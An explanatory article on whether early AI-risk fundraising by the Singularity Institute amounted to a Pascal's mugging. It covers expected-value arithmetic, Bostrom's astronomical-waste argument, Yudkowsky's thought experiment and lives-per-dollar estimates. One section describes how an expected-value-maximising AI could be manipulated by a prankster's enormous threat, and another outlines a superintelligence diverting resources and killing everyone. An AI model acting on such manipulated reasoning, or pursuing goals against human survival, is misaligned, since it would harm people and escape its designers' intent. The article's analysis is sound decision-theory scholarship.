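# The charge that early AI risk fundraising was a case of Pascal's mugging

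## Expected value, existential risk and the Singularity Institute

Between 2009 and 2014, critics repeatedly accused the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence, of justifying its requests for money by multiplying enormous stakes by tiny probabilities. They called this "Pascal's mugging", after a 2007 thought experiment by the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a stranger demands five dollars and backs the demand with an absurdly large threat. Their best-known example was a talk at the institute's 2009 conference, whose calculation came to about eight lives saved per dollar. Yudkowsky denied that the case for his work rested on small probabilities. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

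The dispute depends on a method for comparing charities and an argument about the size of the future. These predate the accusation, and people on both sides accepted much of each.

### Comparing charities by expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a lifeboat crew can answer only one of two calls. It is certain to rescue three people at the first wreck. At the second, it has a 10% chance of rescuing fifty people and a 90% chance of rescuing nobody. The expected value is 3 lives for the first call and (0.1 × 50) + (0.9 × 0) = 5 lives for the second. A crew that maximises expected value therefore goes to the second wreck, even though it will probably rescue nobody.

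The usual defence of such a policy is that it saves more people when the choice is repeated. Over a hundred nights like this one, the second choice saves about 500 people and the first saves 300. This defence is weaker when the choice comes only once, or when the probability is so small that nobody could repeat the gamble often enough for the results to approach the average.

Charity evaluators apply the same calculation to donations. GiveWell, an American nonprofit, looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, and it directed $427 million to them in 2025, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, became the Singularity Institute's best-known critic.

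In May 2026, GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for insecticide-treated bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert about 67,000 deaths, which is roughly $4,100 per life, or about 0.00024 lives per dollar. The cost varies by location, and an earlier GiveWell review, *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), gives a range of $3,000 to $8,000 per life.

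A net costs only about five dollars to buy and deliver, so the larger figure surprises people. GiveWell (2021) explained the gap with a grant in Guinea, where $4,500 bought 1,001 nets. About 795 of them would hang over a bed, protecting 1,431 people at 1.8 people per net. About twelve of those people would die in a normal year, from all causes, and the nets would reduce that to about 11.4. Over the 2.1 years that a net lasts, they would avert 1.3 deaths. GiveWell then lowered the estimate to one because other funders would respond by moving some of their money elsewhere.

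A single net has about a one in a thousand chance of saving a life. Nobody finds this suspicious, and rightly so, because researchers have measured in trials what nets do to malaria, and the Guinea grant covered 1.6 million nets, enough for luck to average out. The estimate is still rough, even though nets are well studied. For the Congo grant, GiveWell's 25th and 75th percentile estimates are 5.4 and 20.8 times its benchmark, a nearly fourfold difference.

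### The argument from the size of the future

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. A large asteroid strike is the standard example. The definition also covers outcomes that people survive but can never recover from, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for putting such risks first. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) started from a different loss, the one caused by delay in settling space. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars to support people, but the stars are already burning, and the energy they give off each year before humanity settles them is lost.

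He then estimated how many lives are lost as a result. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom took one published estimate that advanced machinery could extract 10⁴² computing operations per second from a star, and another that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated human minds running at once. If each mind lives for a century, then every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. He also gave a more conservative figure that counts only biological humans. Ten billion around each star makes 10²³ people, and more than 10¹³ lives lost per second.

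Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for hurrying, because a civilisation that destroys itself never settles any galaxies. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could plausibly cause or prevent last for years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckoned that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For a utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being, ethics therefore reduces to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

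The two population estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, compared with a factor of four for GiveWell's. Bostrom wrote that the exact numbers did not matter so long as they were huge. He was right for his own comparison, because the value of speed and the value of safety both rise in proportion to the number of future people. That number cancels out, so his figure of ten million years would hold even if the galaxies had room for far fewer people. It does not cancel out when a donor compares existential risk with bed nets, so the result depends directly on the estimated size of the future population.

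Extending Bostrom's arithmetic shows the effect. On his conservative figure, a billion years of settlement would contain about 10³⁰ lives. An action that lowered the risk of losing them by one part in 10²⁰, a probability too small to have any practical meaning, would still have an expected value of ten billion lives, more than the present population of the Earth. Bostrom's own example was a reduction of a full percentage point, which is not a tiny probability. But in the next sentence he extended the conclusion to actions with "even the slightest effect" on the chance of eventual settlement, and he set no lower limit. The paper therefore contains both the respectable version of the argument and the one that critics would attack.

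Bostrom thought that much of this argument holds even for people who are not utilitarians. It requires a theory in which a person's welfare does not count for less because many other people are also happy or because it comes later. Even a partial commitment to those two ideas may be enough. The conclusion changes more for someone who thinks that our duties are mainly to people who already exist. On that view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. Bostrom called this a large disaster, in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, and conceded that the best use of effort would then depend on detailed calculations about where a person could contribute most.

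Bostrom then weakened this concession. He argued that some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the resources of the stars, and that, given the poor record of technological forecasts, it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in our lifetimes below, say, 1%. Even a 1% chance of an astronomical good could have astronomical expected value. This step is weaker than the rest of his argument because it assumes that one person's well-being would keep growing with resources far beyond anything on Earth, and Bostrom claimed only that this was not clearly false.

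Readers soon took the paper as guidance on charitable giving. In June 2007 the blogger Peter (2007), in a post named after the paper, *Astronomical Waste*, summarised it as showing that philanthropy should go primarily to preventing the extinction of intelligent life. The meaning of the phrase also changed. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *astronomical waste* points out that most later writers use it for what would be lost through extinction, whereas Bostrom had meant the loss caused by delay.

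### Total probability and probability per dollar

Bostrom's paper does not estimate how much a given sum of money would reduce existential risk, and a donor needs such an estimate to compare an existential risk charity with bed nets. Two different probabilities can be used to make it, and people in the dispute often misunderstood each other because each side meant a different one.

A vaccine programme might cost $500 million and have a 50% chance of wiping out a disease that would otherwise kill a million people. The total probability, the chance that the whole effort succeeds, is one half. The probability per dollar is how much one more dollar raises that chance. If every dollar contributes equally, it is 0.5 divided by 500 million, or one in a billion. A $100 donation raises the chance of success by one in ten million. The expected cost per life saved is $1,000.

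Now suppose that an amateur inventor asks for $100 to build a device in a garage, and that the device has one chance in ten million of wiping out the same disease. The probability per dollar is again one in a billion and the expected cost per life is again $1,000, so expected value gives the donor no reason to prefer one to the other. Most people would still fund the vaccine and turn the inventor down. Part of the reason is that experts can argue sensibly about whether a vaccine programme has a 50% or a 20% chance of success, but nobody can tell a chance of one in ten million from zero. The vaccine's probability per dollar is small only because a large, debatable probability is divided by a large budget, whereas the inventor's probability is tiny before it is divided by anything.

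So a tiny probability per dollar is weak evidence against a charity, and a high total probability does not prove that the next dollar is well spent. GiveWell (2021) illustrated the second point with a hypothetical example in which the first $1 million of mosquito nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 per life. A further $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250, at $8,000 per life. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000. If a vaccine programme already has all the money it can use, another dollar achieves almost nothing, however likely the programme is to succeed.

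Work on an existential risk is harder to evaluate than bed nets or vaccines because extinction happens at most once. There are no death rates to consult or trials to pool, so the total probability of extinction has to be estimated from argument and judgement.

### The institute and its supporters

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and technical change escapes human control. At first the institute meant to build such a machine. On its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, it said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2001 it began work on a programming language, Flare, to help build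 the machine, but cancelled it in 2003.

"Friendly AI" was the institute's term for a smarter-than-human AI whose goals are safe for people, so safety was always a concern to some extent. But between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the risk gradually became the institute's main subject. In 2007 the institute added the word "safe" to its official purpose. In 2010 it added the broader aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technological advances.

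The Singularity Institute was a very small organisation. Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff in February 2011 and noted expenses of around $500,000 a year and income of $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, and Anna Salamon, the researcher who had given the 2009 talk, $36,000. Several junior researchers worked for room and board, and some of them also received $1,500 a month. The staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though a future project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year. By their account, then, an extra dollar in early 2011 was valuable mostly for what it might make possible later.

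A handful of rich people provided most of the institute's money. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005 to 2006, and he supplied $250,000 of the income that Karnofsky noted, between a third and a half of the total. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings, lists the large gifts for 2007: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. The study admits that its expectation of a broad base of small donors was "off base". The same filings show a theft of $118,803 in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, joined the large donors soon afterwards. He and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts between December 2010 and January 2011.

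The institute reached a wider public through the Singularity Summit, a conference it held every year from 2006 to 2012. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil helped start it at Stanford. Admission was free until 2008, and by 2010 the event brought in more than it cost. The 2009 Summit, where Salamon spoke, took place in New York on 3 and 4 October.

Most of the argument about the institute's fundraising took place on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started in February 2009 with essays on reasoning he had written for Overcoming Bias, a blog begun by the economist Robin Hanson. The institute recruited there and valued the site as an introduction to careful thinking about "optimal philanthropy". Its readers were therefore used to multiplying probabilities by lives, and many of them would object to how the institute's supporters did it. Some readers also followed GiveWell. By June 2010 several of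 GiveWell's followers had asked it what a donation to the institute was worth. GiveWell replied in *Singularity Summit* (2010), whose author knew the subject only from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and talking to Vassar.

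## The thought experiment Yudkowsky named in 2007

Yudkowsky published his thought experiment on Overcoming Bias on 19 October 2007. He adapted it from a much older argument about belief in God.

### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal thought that reason cannot settle whether God exists, and that everyone has to bet on the answer anyway. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, betting on God brings an infinite reward if God exists and a finite amount if not, while betting against God brings a finite amount either way. If the probability that God exists is p, the expected value of betting on God is (p × ∞) + (1 − p) × (a finite amount), which is infinite for any p above zero. By this argument, a believer who puts the probability at one in two and a sceptic who puts it at one in a trillion should both bet on God.

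A common objection to Pascal's Wager is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to Heaven, so every bet has an infinite expected value and the argument favours none of them. Yudkowsky accepted this objection. He wrote that infinities are all the same size, so it is easy to argue that they cancel out. He wanted a version with finite numbers, which do not cancel so easily.

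### The threat and the size of the number

In Yudkowsky (2007), *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he is not paid. Alluding to the film *The Matrix*, he is claiming that our world is a computer simulation and that he has access to a far larger computer outside it.

The carets stand for the arrows in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for very large numbers. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. That is about a thousand times the number of people now alive.

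Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation. The number 3^^^3, which has one arrow fewer than the number in the stranger's threat, equals 3^^(3^^3), a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high. By comparison, 3^^3 is a tower of only three. A tower of four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, has 81. With five threes, the number of digits is itself a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, and the tower for 3^^^3 has more than seven trillion further threes.

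### Why the payoff outruns the penalty

The obvious answer is that the stranger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky agreed, but asked whether a perfectly consistent reasoner would give the threat a probability small enough to offset the size of the threatened harm.

He took his rule for probabilities from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program, and each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses the hypothesis halves its prior, the probability assigned before considering the evidence. Some penalty for length is unavoidable, because the number of possible programs doubles with each added bit and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one.

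The penalty is severe by everyday standards, since a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a probability of about one in a million. Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out in *Pascal's Muggle* that ordinary evidence can still overcome it. For example, anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence that had about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

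The penalty grows as fast as the number if someone has to write the number out in full. Each additional digit makes the number about ten times larger, and because an arbitrary digit takes about 3.3 bits, it also makes the hypothesis ten times less likely. But some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, and the rule counts only the length of the program, not its running time or memory use.

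Suppose, for illustration, that the stranger's basic story takes 100 bits to specify and each additional arrow takes one more bit.

| People threatened | Prior probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3^3 = 27 | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹ | about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 3^^3 ≈ 7.6 trillion | 1 in 2¹⁰¹, or about 4 × 10⁻³¹ | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 3^^^3 | 1 in 2¹⁰², or about 2 × 10⁻³¹ | practically still 3^^^3 |

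The second arrow halves the probability and multiplies the expected deaths by about 140 billion. Nobody should pay five dollars to avert either of the first two threats. Dividing the number in the third row by 2¹⁰² makes no noticeable difference.

The complexity of the stranger's claim does not make it improbable enough to solve the problem. Yudkowsky conceded that "magic powers" are far more complicated than the words suggest, because a full description has to include the laws of the outside universe and the stranger's connection to it. He then imagined a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and a 1. Multiplying that probability by 3^^^^3 still gives roughly 3^^^^3.

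Smaller threats can fail, and Yudkowsky's 2013 post gives a rough idea of how large a threat must be to work. If the stranger threatens a googol people (10¹⁰⁰), a story longer than about 332 bits is improbable enough to cancel the number, and a full description of the stranger's universe could easily be that long. If he threatens a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol), the story would need to be roughly a googol bits long to cancel the number. That is far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no such story is that complicated.

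### Two quick answers

Readers of the 2007 post proposed ways to dismiss the stranger, and Yudkowsky answered several of them in the comments. One proposal was that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if he gets the money as if he doesn't, so the two possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky replied that they would have to cancel exactly. There is no reason the two probabilities would come out equal if a program calculated them, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake the tiniest difference would outweigh everything else. The stranger's words are also evidence, however weak, for one possibility over the other.

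Another reader argued that anyone who can imagine a number as large as 3^^^^3 can also imagine a probability as small as one in 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky agreed that such probabilities exist, but said that a reasoner has to calculate a probability rather than choose a convenient one. He added that an event does not become less likely merely because it would be terrible. For example, the physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere could not skip the calculation just because so many people would die.

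This second reply is right about physics but less convincing about strangers who ask for money. The size of a promise is often a reason to doubt it, because a liar can name a large number as easily as a small one. This alone does not solve the problem, because the doubt would have to grow as fast as the promise, even for numbers as large as 3^^^^3, and ordinary experience with liars does not justify doubt that extreme.

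### What Yudkowsky took the puzzle to show

Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay the mugger. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars because doing so seemed "rational". But he lacked a principle that explained the refusal. He had discussed a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006 without finding a satisfactory answer, and he invited philosophers who read the blog to try.

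The post is about designing an artificial intelligence and does not discuss charity. A person facing the stranger would laugh and walk away, even without being able to say why. A machine that followed Solomonoff induction and maximised expected value would act on the result of its calculation, because it would have no separate common sense to reject it with. Yudkowsky feared that somebody might try the mugging on such a machine as a joke, and that remote possibilities involving 3^^^^3 lives would then outweigh the fate of the Earth in its decisions.

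He was also unwilling to solve the problem with an ad hoc rule. One such rule would lower the probability of any hypothesis that requires a great deal of computation. That would justify dismissing the stranger's claim, but it would also make it likely that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop requires less computation than real galaxies.

Charity came up in the comments as a joke. One reader suggested that a true altruist would find it sensible to pay, and Yudkowsky asked whether anyone wanted to mug him. Someone replied that without a five-dollar donation to the Singularity Institute, a man in China would die of a heart attack because Friendly AI had come too late. Another commenter objected that this was not a proper mugging and offered a version in which the whole multiverse was at stake.

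### Hanson's suggestion

The proposal that impressed Yudkowsky most came from Robin Hanson, who suggested that situations in which huge numbers of people get hurt should have a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. Yudkowsky saw the point only after Michael Vassar, later the institute's president, replied that this was easy to prove. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, quotes and discusses Hanson's comment.

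If the lives of N people depend on one person's decision, then nearly everyone in that world is one of the N, not the person deciding. Someone who does not yet know which position they occupy should therefore give themselves only about a 1/N chance of being the one who decides. The expected number of lives at stake is then about N × 1/N = 1, whatever N is. The improbability of the stranger's story lowers this number further, and he cannot raise it by adding arrows to make N larger.

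This answer is better than an arbitrary refusal because it gives a reason for the low probability, but Vassar himself found a gap in it. The argument relies on the chance that the reader might have been one of the victims. If the stranger instead threatens to create a farm with 3^^^^^3 suffering pigs, and the reader could not have been a pig, the number of pigs does not lower the probability. The threat then works again on anyone who thinks the suffering of pigs matters.

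*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises a different objection. Global warming could affect hundreds of billions or trillions of people over the coming centuries, so Hanson's rule seems to put the odds against people today being able to do anything about it at hundreds of billions or trillions to one. The objection is weaker than it looks, because these are only starting odds. Overcoming odds of a trillion to one takes about as much evidence as the results of 40 coin flips provide, and people have far more evidence than that about when they live and what they can affect. The essay's other objection is harder to answer. In an infinite universe, everyone could be in a position to affect N people, so the argument from rarity would no longer apply. In 2013, Yudkowsky developed Hanson's idea into a proposal he called the leverage penalty.

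### Bostrom's version

The puzzle reached academic philosophy in July 2009, when the journal *Analysis* published a three-page dialogue by Nick Bostrom. A footnote in Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, credits Yudkowsky with naming the problem. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun has to rely on argument to rob Pascal.

Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres. The mugger first offers to bring back double that the next day, and then ten times the wallet's contents. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. That looks like a good deal at those odds, but Pascal sees that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less believable than a promise of 100.

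The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension with magical powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. They agree that the 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange, which at Pascal's odds has an expected value of 100 days. After giving up the wallet, Pascal would still expect to gain 99 days, so he hands it over.

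Pascal loses because he commits to one probability before he hears the offer. He was right at first to give less credence to the larger promise. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the philosopher Peter Baumann made this objection in the same issue of the journal, calling it extremely implausible that the probability would not depend on the size of the promise. But the objection does not fully solve Pascal's problem, because he also has to lower his credence at least as fast as the promise grows, and he has no rule that requires him to.

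Yudkowsky later complained that Bostrom's numbers were too small. Bostrom's final offer is 10¹⁸ days, and Yudkowsky was willing to put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 10¹⁸. His own puzzle required a payoff so large that no reasonable penalty for complexity could offset it. He admitted in *Pascal's Muggle* that he had not made this clear in 2007, though his original post opens by saying that a wager can grow much faster than its complexity. The difference matters for charity because Bostrom's offer is much closer in size to the figures in arguments about humanity's future than 3^^^^3 is.

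### Bounded utility and its cost

Bostrom's Pascal tells the mugger that his utility function is unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be for him. Many people have thought this is his mistake. If no outcome can be worth more than some maximum M, then a promise with probability p can never be worth more than p × M. Suppose M is equivalent to ten billion lives. If a stranger's story has a probability of one in 10³⁰, his offer is then worth at most 10⁻²⁰ of a life, however large a number he names.

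A mathematical argument also supports a limit. De Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, studied an agent that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer could express. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that when a computer can calculate such an agent's utility function, the agent's expected utilities are well defined only if the function is bounded.

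The proof begins with a numbered list of all computer programs. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces from a given input. B grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. De Blanc assumed that the agent's probabilities shrink no faster than some computable rate, so B grows large enough to outweigh them infinitely often. Each time, there is a hypothesis whose utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1 in absolute value. Expected utility is the sum of these products over all hypotheses, and a sum with infinitely many terms of that size does not converge.

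This is worse than losing five dollars because the agent has no defined expected utility for paying, refusing or doing anything else, even if nobody ever threatens it. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes what happens. He listed several ways to avoid the problem, such as considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no computer can calculate, and suggested that a bounded utility function may be the simplest.

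The drawback is that an agent with a limit must eventually stop caring much about additional good. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a rational Gandhi whose mission is to reduce human suffering. If his limit is too low, he loses interest while many people still need help, and if it is too high, a mugger can still exploit him. There is no obvious way to choose the right limit.

A gradual limit avoids the sudden loss of interest but not the underlying problem. One commenter on the 2007 post proposed replacing a utility of f with f / (f + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If f counts lives saved in units of ten billion, saving ten billion people scores 0.5 and saving a trillion scores 0.99, so saving a hundred times as many lives is worth less than twice as much. This agent would rather save ten billion people for certain than take a 50% chance of saving any finite number, however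 large. The remedy therefore also changes decisions that don't involve muggers or tiny probabilities.

It also undermines the argument of *Astronomical Waste*, which depends on each future life adding as much value as the one before. A donor who avoids the mugger by setting a limit near Earth's present population can no longer give 10³⁰ future lives anything like their full weight. Yudkowsky was reluctant to use a limit to escape such paradoxes. When a commenter raised the St Petersburg paradox, a gamble with an infinite expected payout, he answered that the casino's resources are finite, so the value of the winnings did not need a limit.

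*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also considers treating all sufficiently small probabilities as zero, and shows how to exploit anyone who does. Suppose a man ignores any chance of one in twenty or less. Someone offers him a game with a twenty-sided die in which he wins a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and loses everything he owns on a 20. He will think he cannot lose, so he will keep playing until he rolls a 20. The same game works against someone with a lower threshold if the die has more sides.

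### What counts as a mugging in the strict sense

An argument must meet several conditions to be a Pascal's mugging in Yudkowsky's original sense. One is that the total probability of the promised outcome must be tiny, not just the probability per dollar, so a donation to the vaccine programme does not qualify. Neither do ordinary precautions against rare disasters. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of pilots, whom most people admire for training for emergencies they will probably never face.

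The argument for acting must also depend on the tiny chance of an enormous outcome. If the action would be worth taking without that chance, the person has not been mugged.

Finally, the payoff must be finite but able to grow faster than its probability shrinks, so that the person making the claim can overcome any doubt by naming a larger number. The garage inventor with one chance in ten million of wiping out a disease does not meet this condition. His device can save only as many people as the disease would kill, so a listener who puts his chances at one in ten billion can turn him down, and he cannot respond by promising more.

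This last condition excludes many offers that combine huge stakes with tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that stakes up to about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, do not create the problem he had in mind. By that standard, one chance in 10²⁰ of saving 10³⁰ lives is not a Pascal's mugging, even though the case for taking it depends on a probability far too small for anyone to estimate. The probability was higher than that in Bostrom's story, where Pascal gave up his wallet. Karnofsky and other critics later used the phrase more loosely, to include such offers.

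## Lives-per-dollar estimates and donation appeals, 2009 to 2011

Anna Salamon gave the first and last talks at the 2009 Singularity Summit. In the first, she argued that an AI smarter than people could kill everyone. In the last, "How Much it Matters to Know What Matters", she estimated the value of working to prevent this at about 800 lives per $100. The estimate became the critics' favourite example of an argument from tiny probabilities, although the main probability in the calculation was 7%.

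### The argument behind the numbers

In her opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon described a process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones, perhaps much faster than people can react. She argued that such a machine could reach almost any goal more easily by diverting the matter and energy that people depend on. It would not need to be hostile to do this. Even if people were of some use to it, it could probably design something more useful to replace them.

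Her remedy was to settle the machine's goals before anyone switched it on. Nobody can predict how every possible mind will behave, but a designer only has to build one that is predictable. She thought people could start straight away by working on moral psychology, theoretical computer science and human decision-making.

Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, called Salamon's talk a qualitative analysis. Salamon gave no odds or costs in it, leaving those for the closing session.

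### Four probabilities and a price

She began the closing talk by saying that most people act out of habit or to fill a role and seldom work out what would achieve their goals. She urged the audience to write down rough estimates even on subjects they knew little about, arguing that every decision depends on some estimate anyway and that other people can find the mistakes in a written one. She then applied this advice to AI.

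A LessWrong reader repeated her four inputs in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post the talk had inspired.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds the AI, before humanity dies out in some other way | 80% | 80% |
| Without safeguards, the AI kills everyone | 80% | 64% |
| People manage to create safeguards | 40% | 25.6% |
| Current work is the reason they manage it | 30% | 7.7% |

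Salamon showed the product as 7%, the amount by which the current work lowers the probability that everyone dies. In her model, that probability is about 38% with the work and about 46% without it. The 7% was easy to misunderstand at the pace of a conference talk, and the reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), blogging from the hall, guessed that it was the chance of the world ending.

Seven per cent of 7 billion people is 490 million expected lives. Salamon divided this total by the effort required and got "something like 800 lives" for each half-day of work and the same for each $100, which is eight lives per dollar, or about 12 cents per life. Her result implies that she divided by about $60 million (490 million lives at eight lives per dollar), though this figure is not quoted from the talk.

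At 800 lives per half-day of work, 490 million lives correspond to about 610,000 half-days, or some 1,200 years of work for one person at 250 days a year. Spread over that work, $60 million comes to about $100 per half-day, or $50,000 a year, which is within the range of salaries that Karnofsky noted at the institute in 2011. The institute spent around $500,000 a year at that time and would have needed more than a century to spend $60 million, so that figure only makes sense as the cost of a much larger effort.

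This calculation contains both of the probabilities that people later confused. The total probability that current work prevents the catastrophe is 7%. The probability per dollar is that figure divided by $61 million, or roughly one in a billion, the same as for the imaginary vaccine programme with a 50% chance of success. The payoff is also limited to people now alive, so nobody could make the offer more attractive by naming a larger number. The calculation may have other flaws, but it is not a Pascal's mugging by Yudkowsky's 2007 definition.

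One flaw in the estimate is that the division gives the average value of a dollar, not the value of the next one. The next dollar could be worth much more in a promising field with almost no money, or much less in a field that has run out of good researchers to hire.

### How much the inputs matter

Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much. She said it contained many simplifications and estimated figures, and that anyone who thought the stakes might be high should redo it more carefully. But she added that she had discussed it with a lot of people and "the bargain seems robust". If AI developed gradually (a "soft takeoff"), she thought the number of lives saved per dollar might fall by a factor of ten. Saving a life would then still cost $1.25, about 3,000 times cheaper than GiveWell's 2026 estimate for bed nets in the Congo.

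She had a point about the individual numbers. Halving all four probabilities divides the result by 16, which leaves half a life saved per dollar. Dividing each by ten gives a cost of $1,250 per life saved, which is still less than the figure for bed nets. A sceptic who accepts the form of the calculation and disputes only its inputs will have trouble showing that the institute is a poor use of money.

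The calculation is much more vulnerable to an omitted step, and *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* suggests one. The post gives a 20% chance that intelligence is "clean", meaning that a designer can prove things about it, and a 60% chance that it is "messy" and builders have to experiment. For the clean world, it keeps Salamon's inputs. For the messy world, it uses 70%, 80%, 30% and 20%, which multiply to about 3%. Weighted by the chance of each world, the results are 1.4% for the clean world and 1.8% for the messy one, so the two are about equally important.

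Clean and messy AI designs call for different actions. The institute worked on clean designs, and the post's author thought it discouraged work on messy ones. If AI turned out to be messy, that policy would leave people less prepared, and a donation to the institute might cause more deaths than it prevented. A reader replied that work on the wrong kind of AI would come to nothing, and might even give useful ideas to people working on the other kind. The post's author cared little about the exact figures and was willing to make all of them much smaller.

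The possibility that a donation does harm is a more serious objection than doubts about whether 80% should be 40%. Salamon's chain of estimates does not allow for a negative effect, yet large stakes magnify harm as much as benefit. A donor who does not know whether a dollar helps or does harm therefore learns nothing from multiplying by 7 billion.

Other reactions were cruder. One reader of the post called a statement like "80% that AI will kill us" devoid of content. The New Atlantis's reporter wrote that estimates of this kind are always a little absurd and that these seemed "especially silly", but didn't say which step was wrong. The reporter also wrote that Salamon ended the talk by saying people should think "damn hard" about the risks and benefits, and should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute.

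### What $1,000 would buy

Salamon soon used the figure in a direct appeal. A LessWrong reader with $1,000 to give asked why it should go to the institute rather than the SENS Foundation, which funds research on ageing. She answered that the institute reduced existential risk at a rate she "might very crudely ballpark" at eight expected current lives per dollar, plus orders of magnitude more future lives. She suggested that the reader make a similar estimate for SENS, and mentioned Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as another good place to donate.

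Her answer was unusually specific about what the money would do. She wrote that the institute was "strongly money-limited", with a backlog of papers that nobody had time to write, and that $1,000 would pay for nearly a month of a junior researcher's work. Its 2009 summer programme had cost about $30,000 and brought in 15 people for various periods over three months. Some wrote conference papers, at least three went on doing useful research, and at least three more planned to earn money and donate it.

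At eight lives per dollar, a $30,000 programme saves 240,000 people. The estimate is much harder to believe in this form than as a percentage of 7 billion, but that doesn't refute it. Most of the programme's expected value would come from the possibility that one of its graduates later did something decisive. The average doesn't describe a typical visitor, and nobody thought that each of the 15 had saved 16,000 people. The claim of eight lives per dollar also fits badly with what the institute's staff told Karnofsky in February 2011, which was that they had no immediate plans for more funding.

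Another reader calculated that the institute was at least 1,500 times as effective as the best charities GiveWell had found, and that a $150 donation would save as many people as Oskar Schindler did. The reader noted that ordinary charities do good bit by bit, while the institute would either completely succeed or fail, but concluded, "Still, expected utility is expected utility."

### Kruel's quotation and Salamon's withdrawal

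In September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a blogger and frequent critic of the institute, published a list of numbers associated with it. In one entry he quoted Salamon as saying "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". She cannot have used those exact words in 2009, because the institute did not take that name until 2013.

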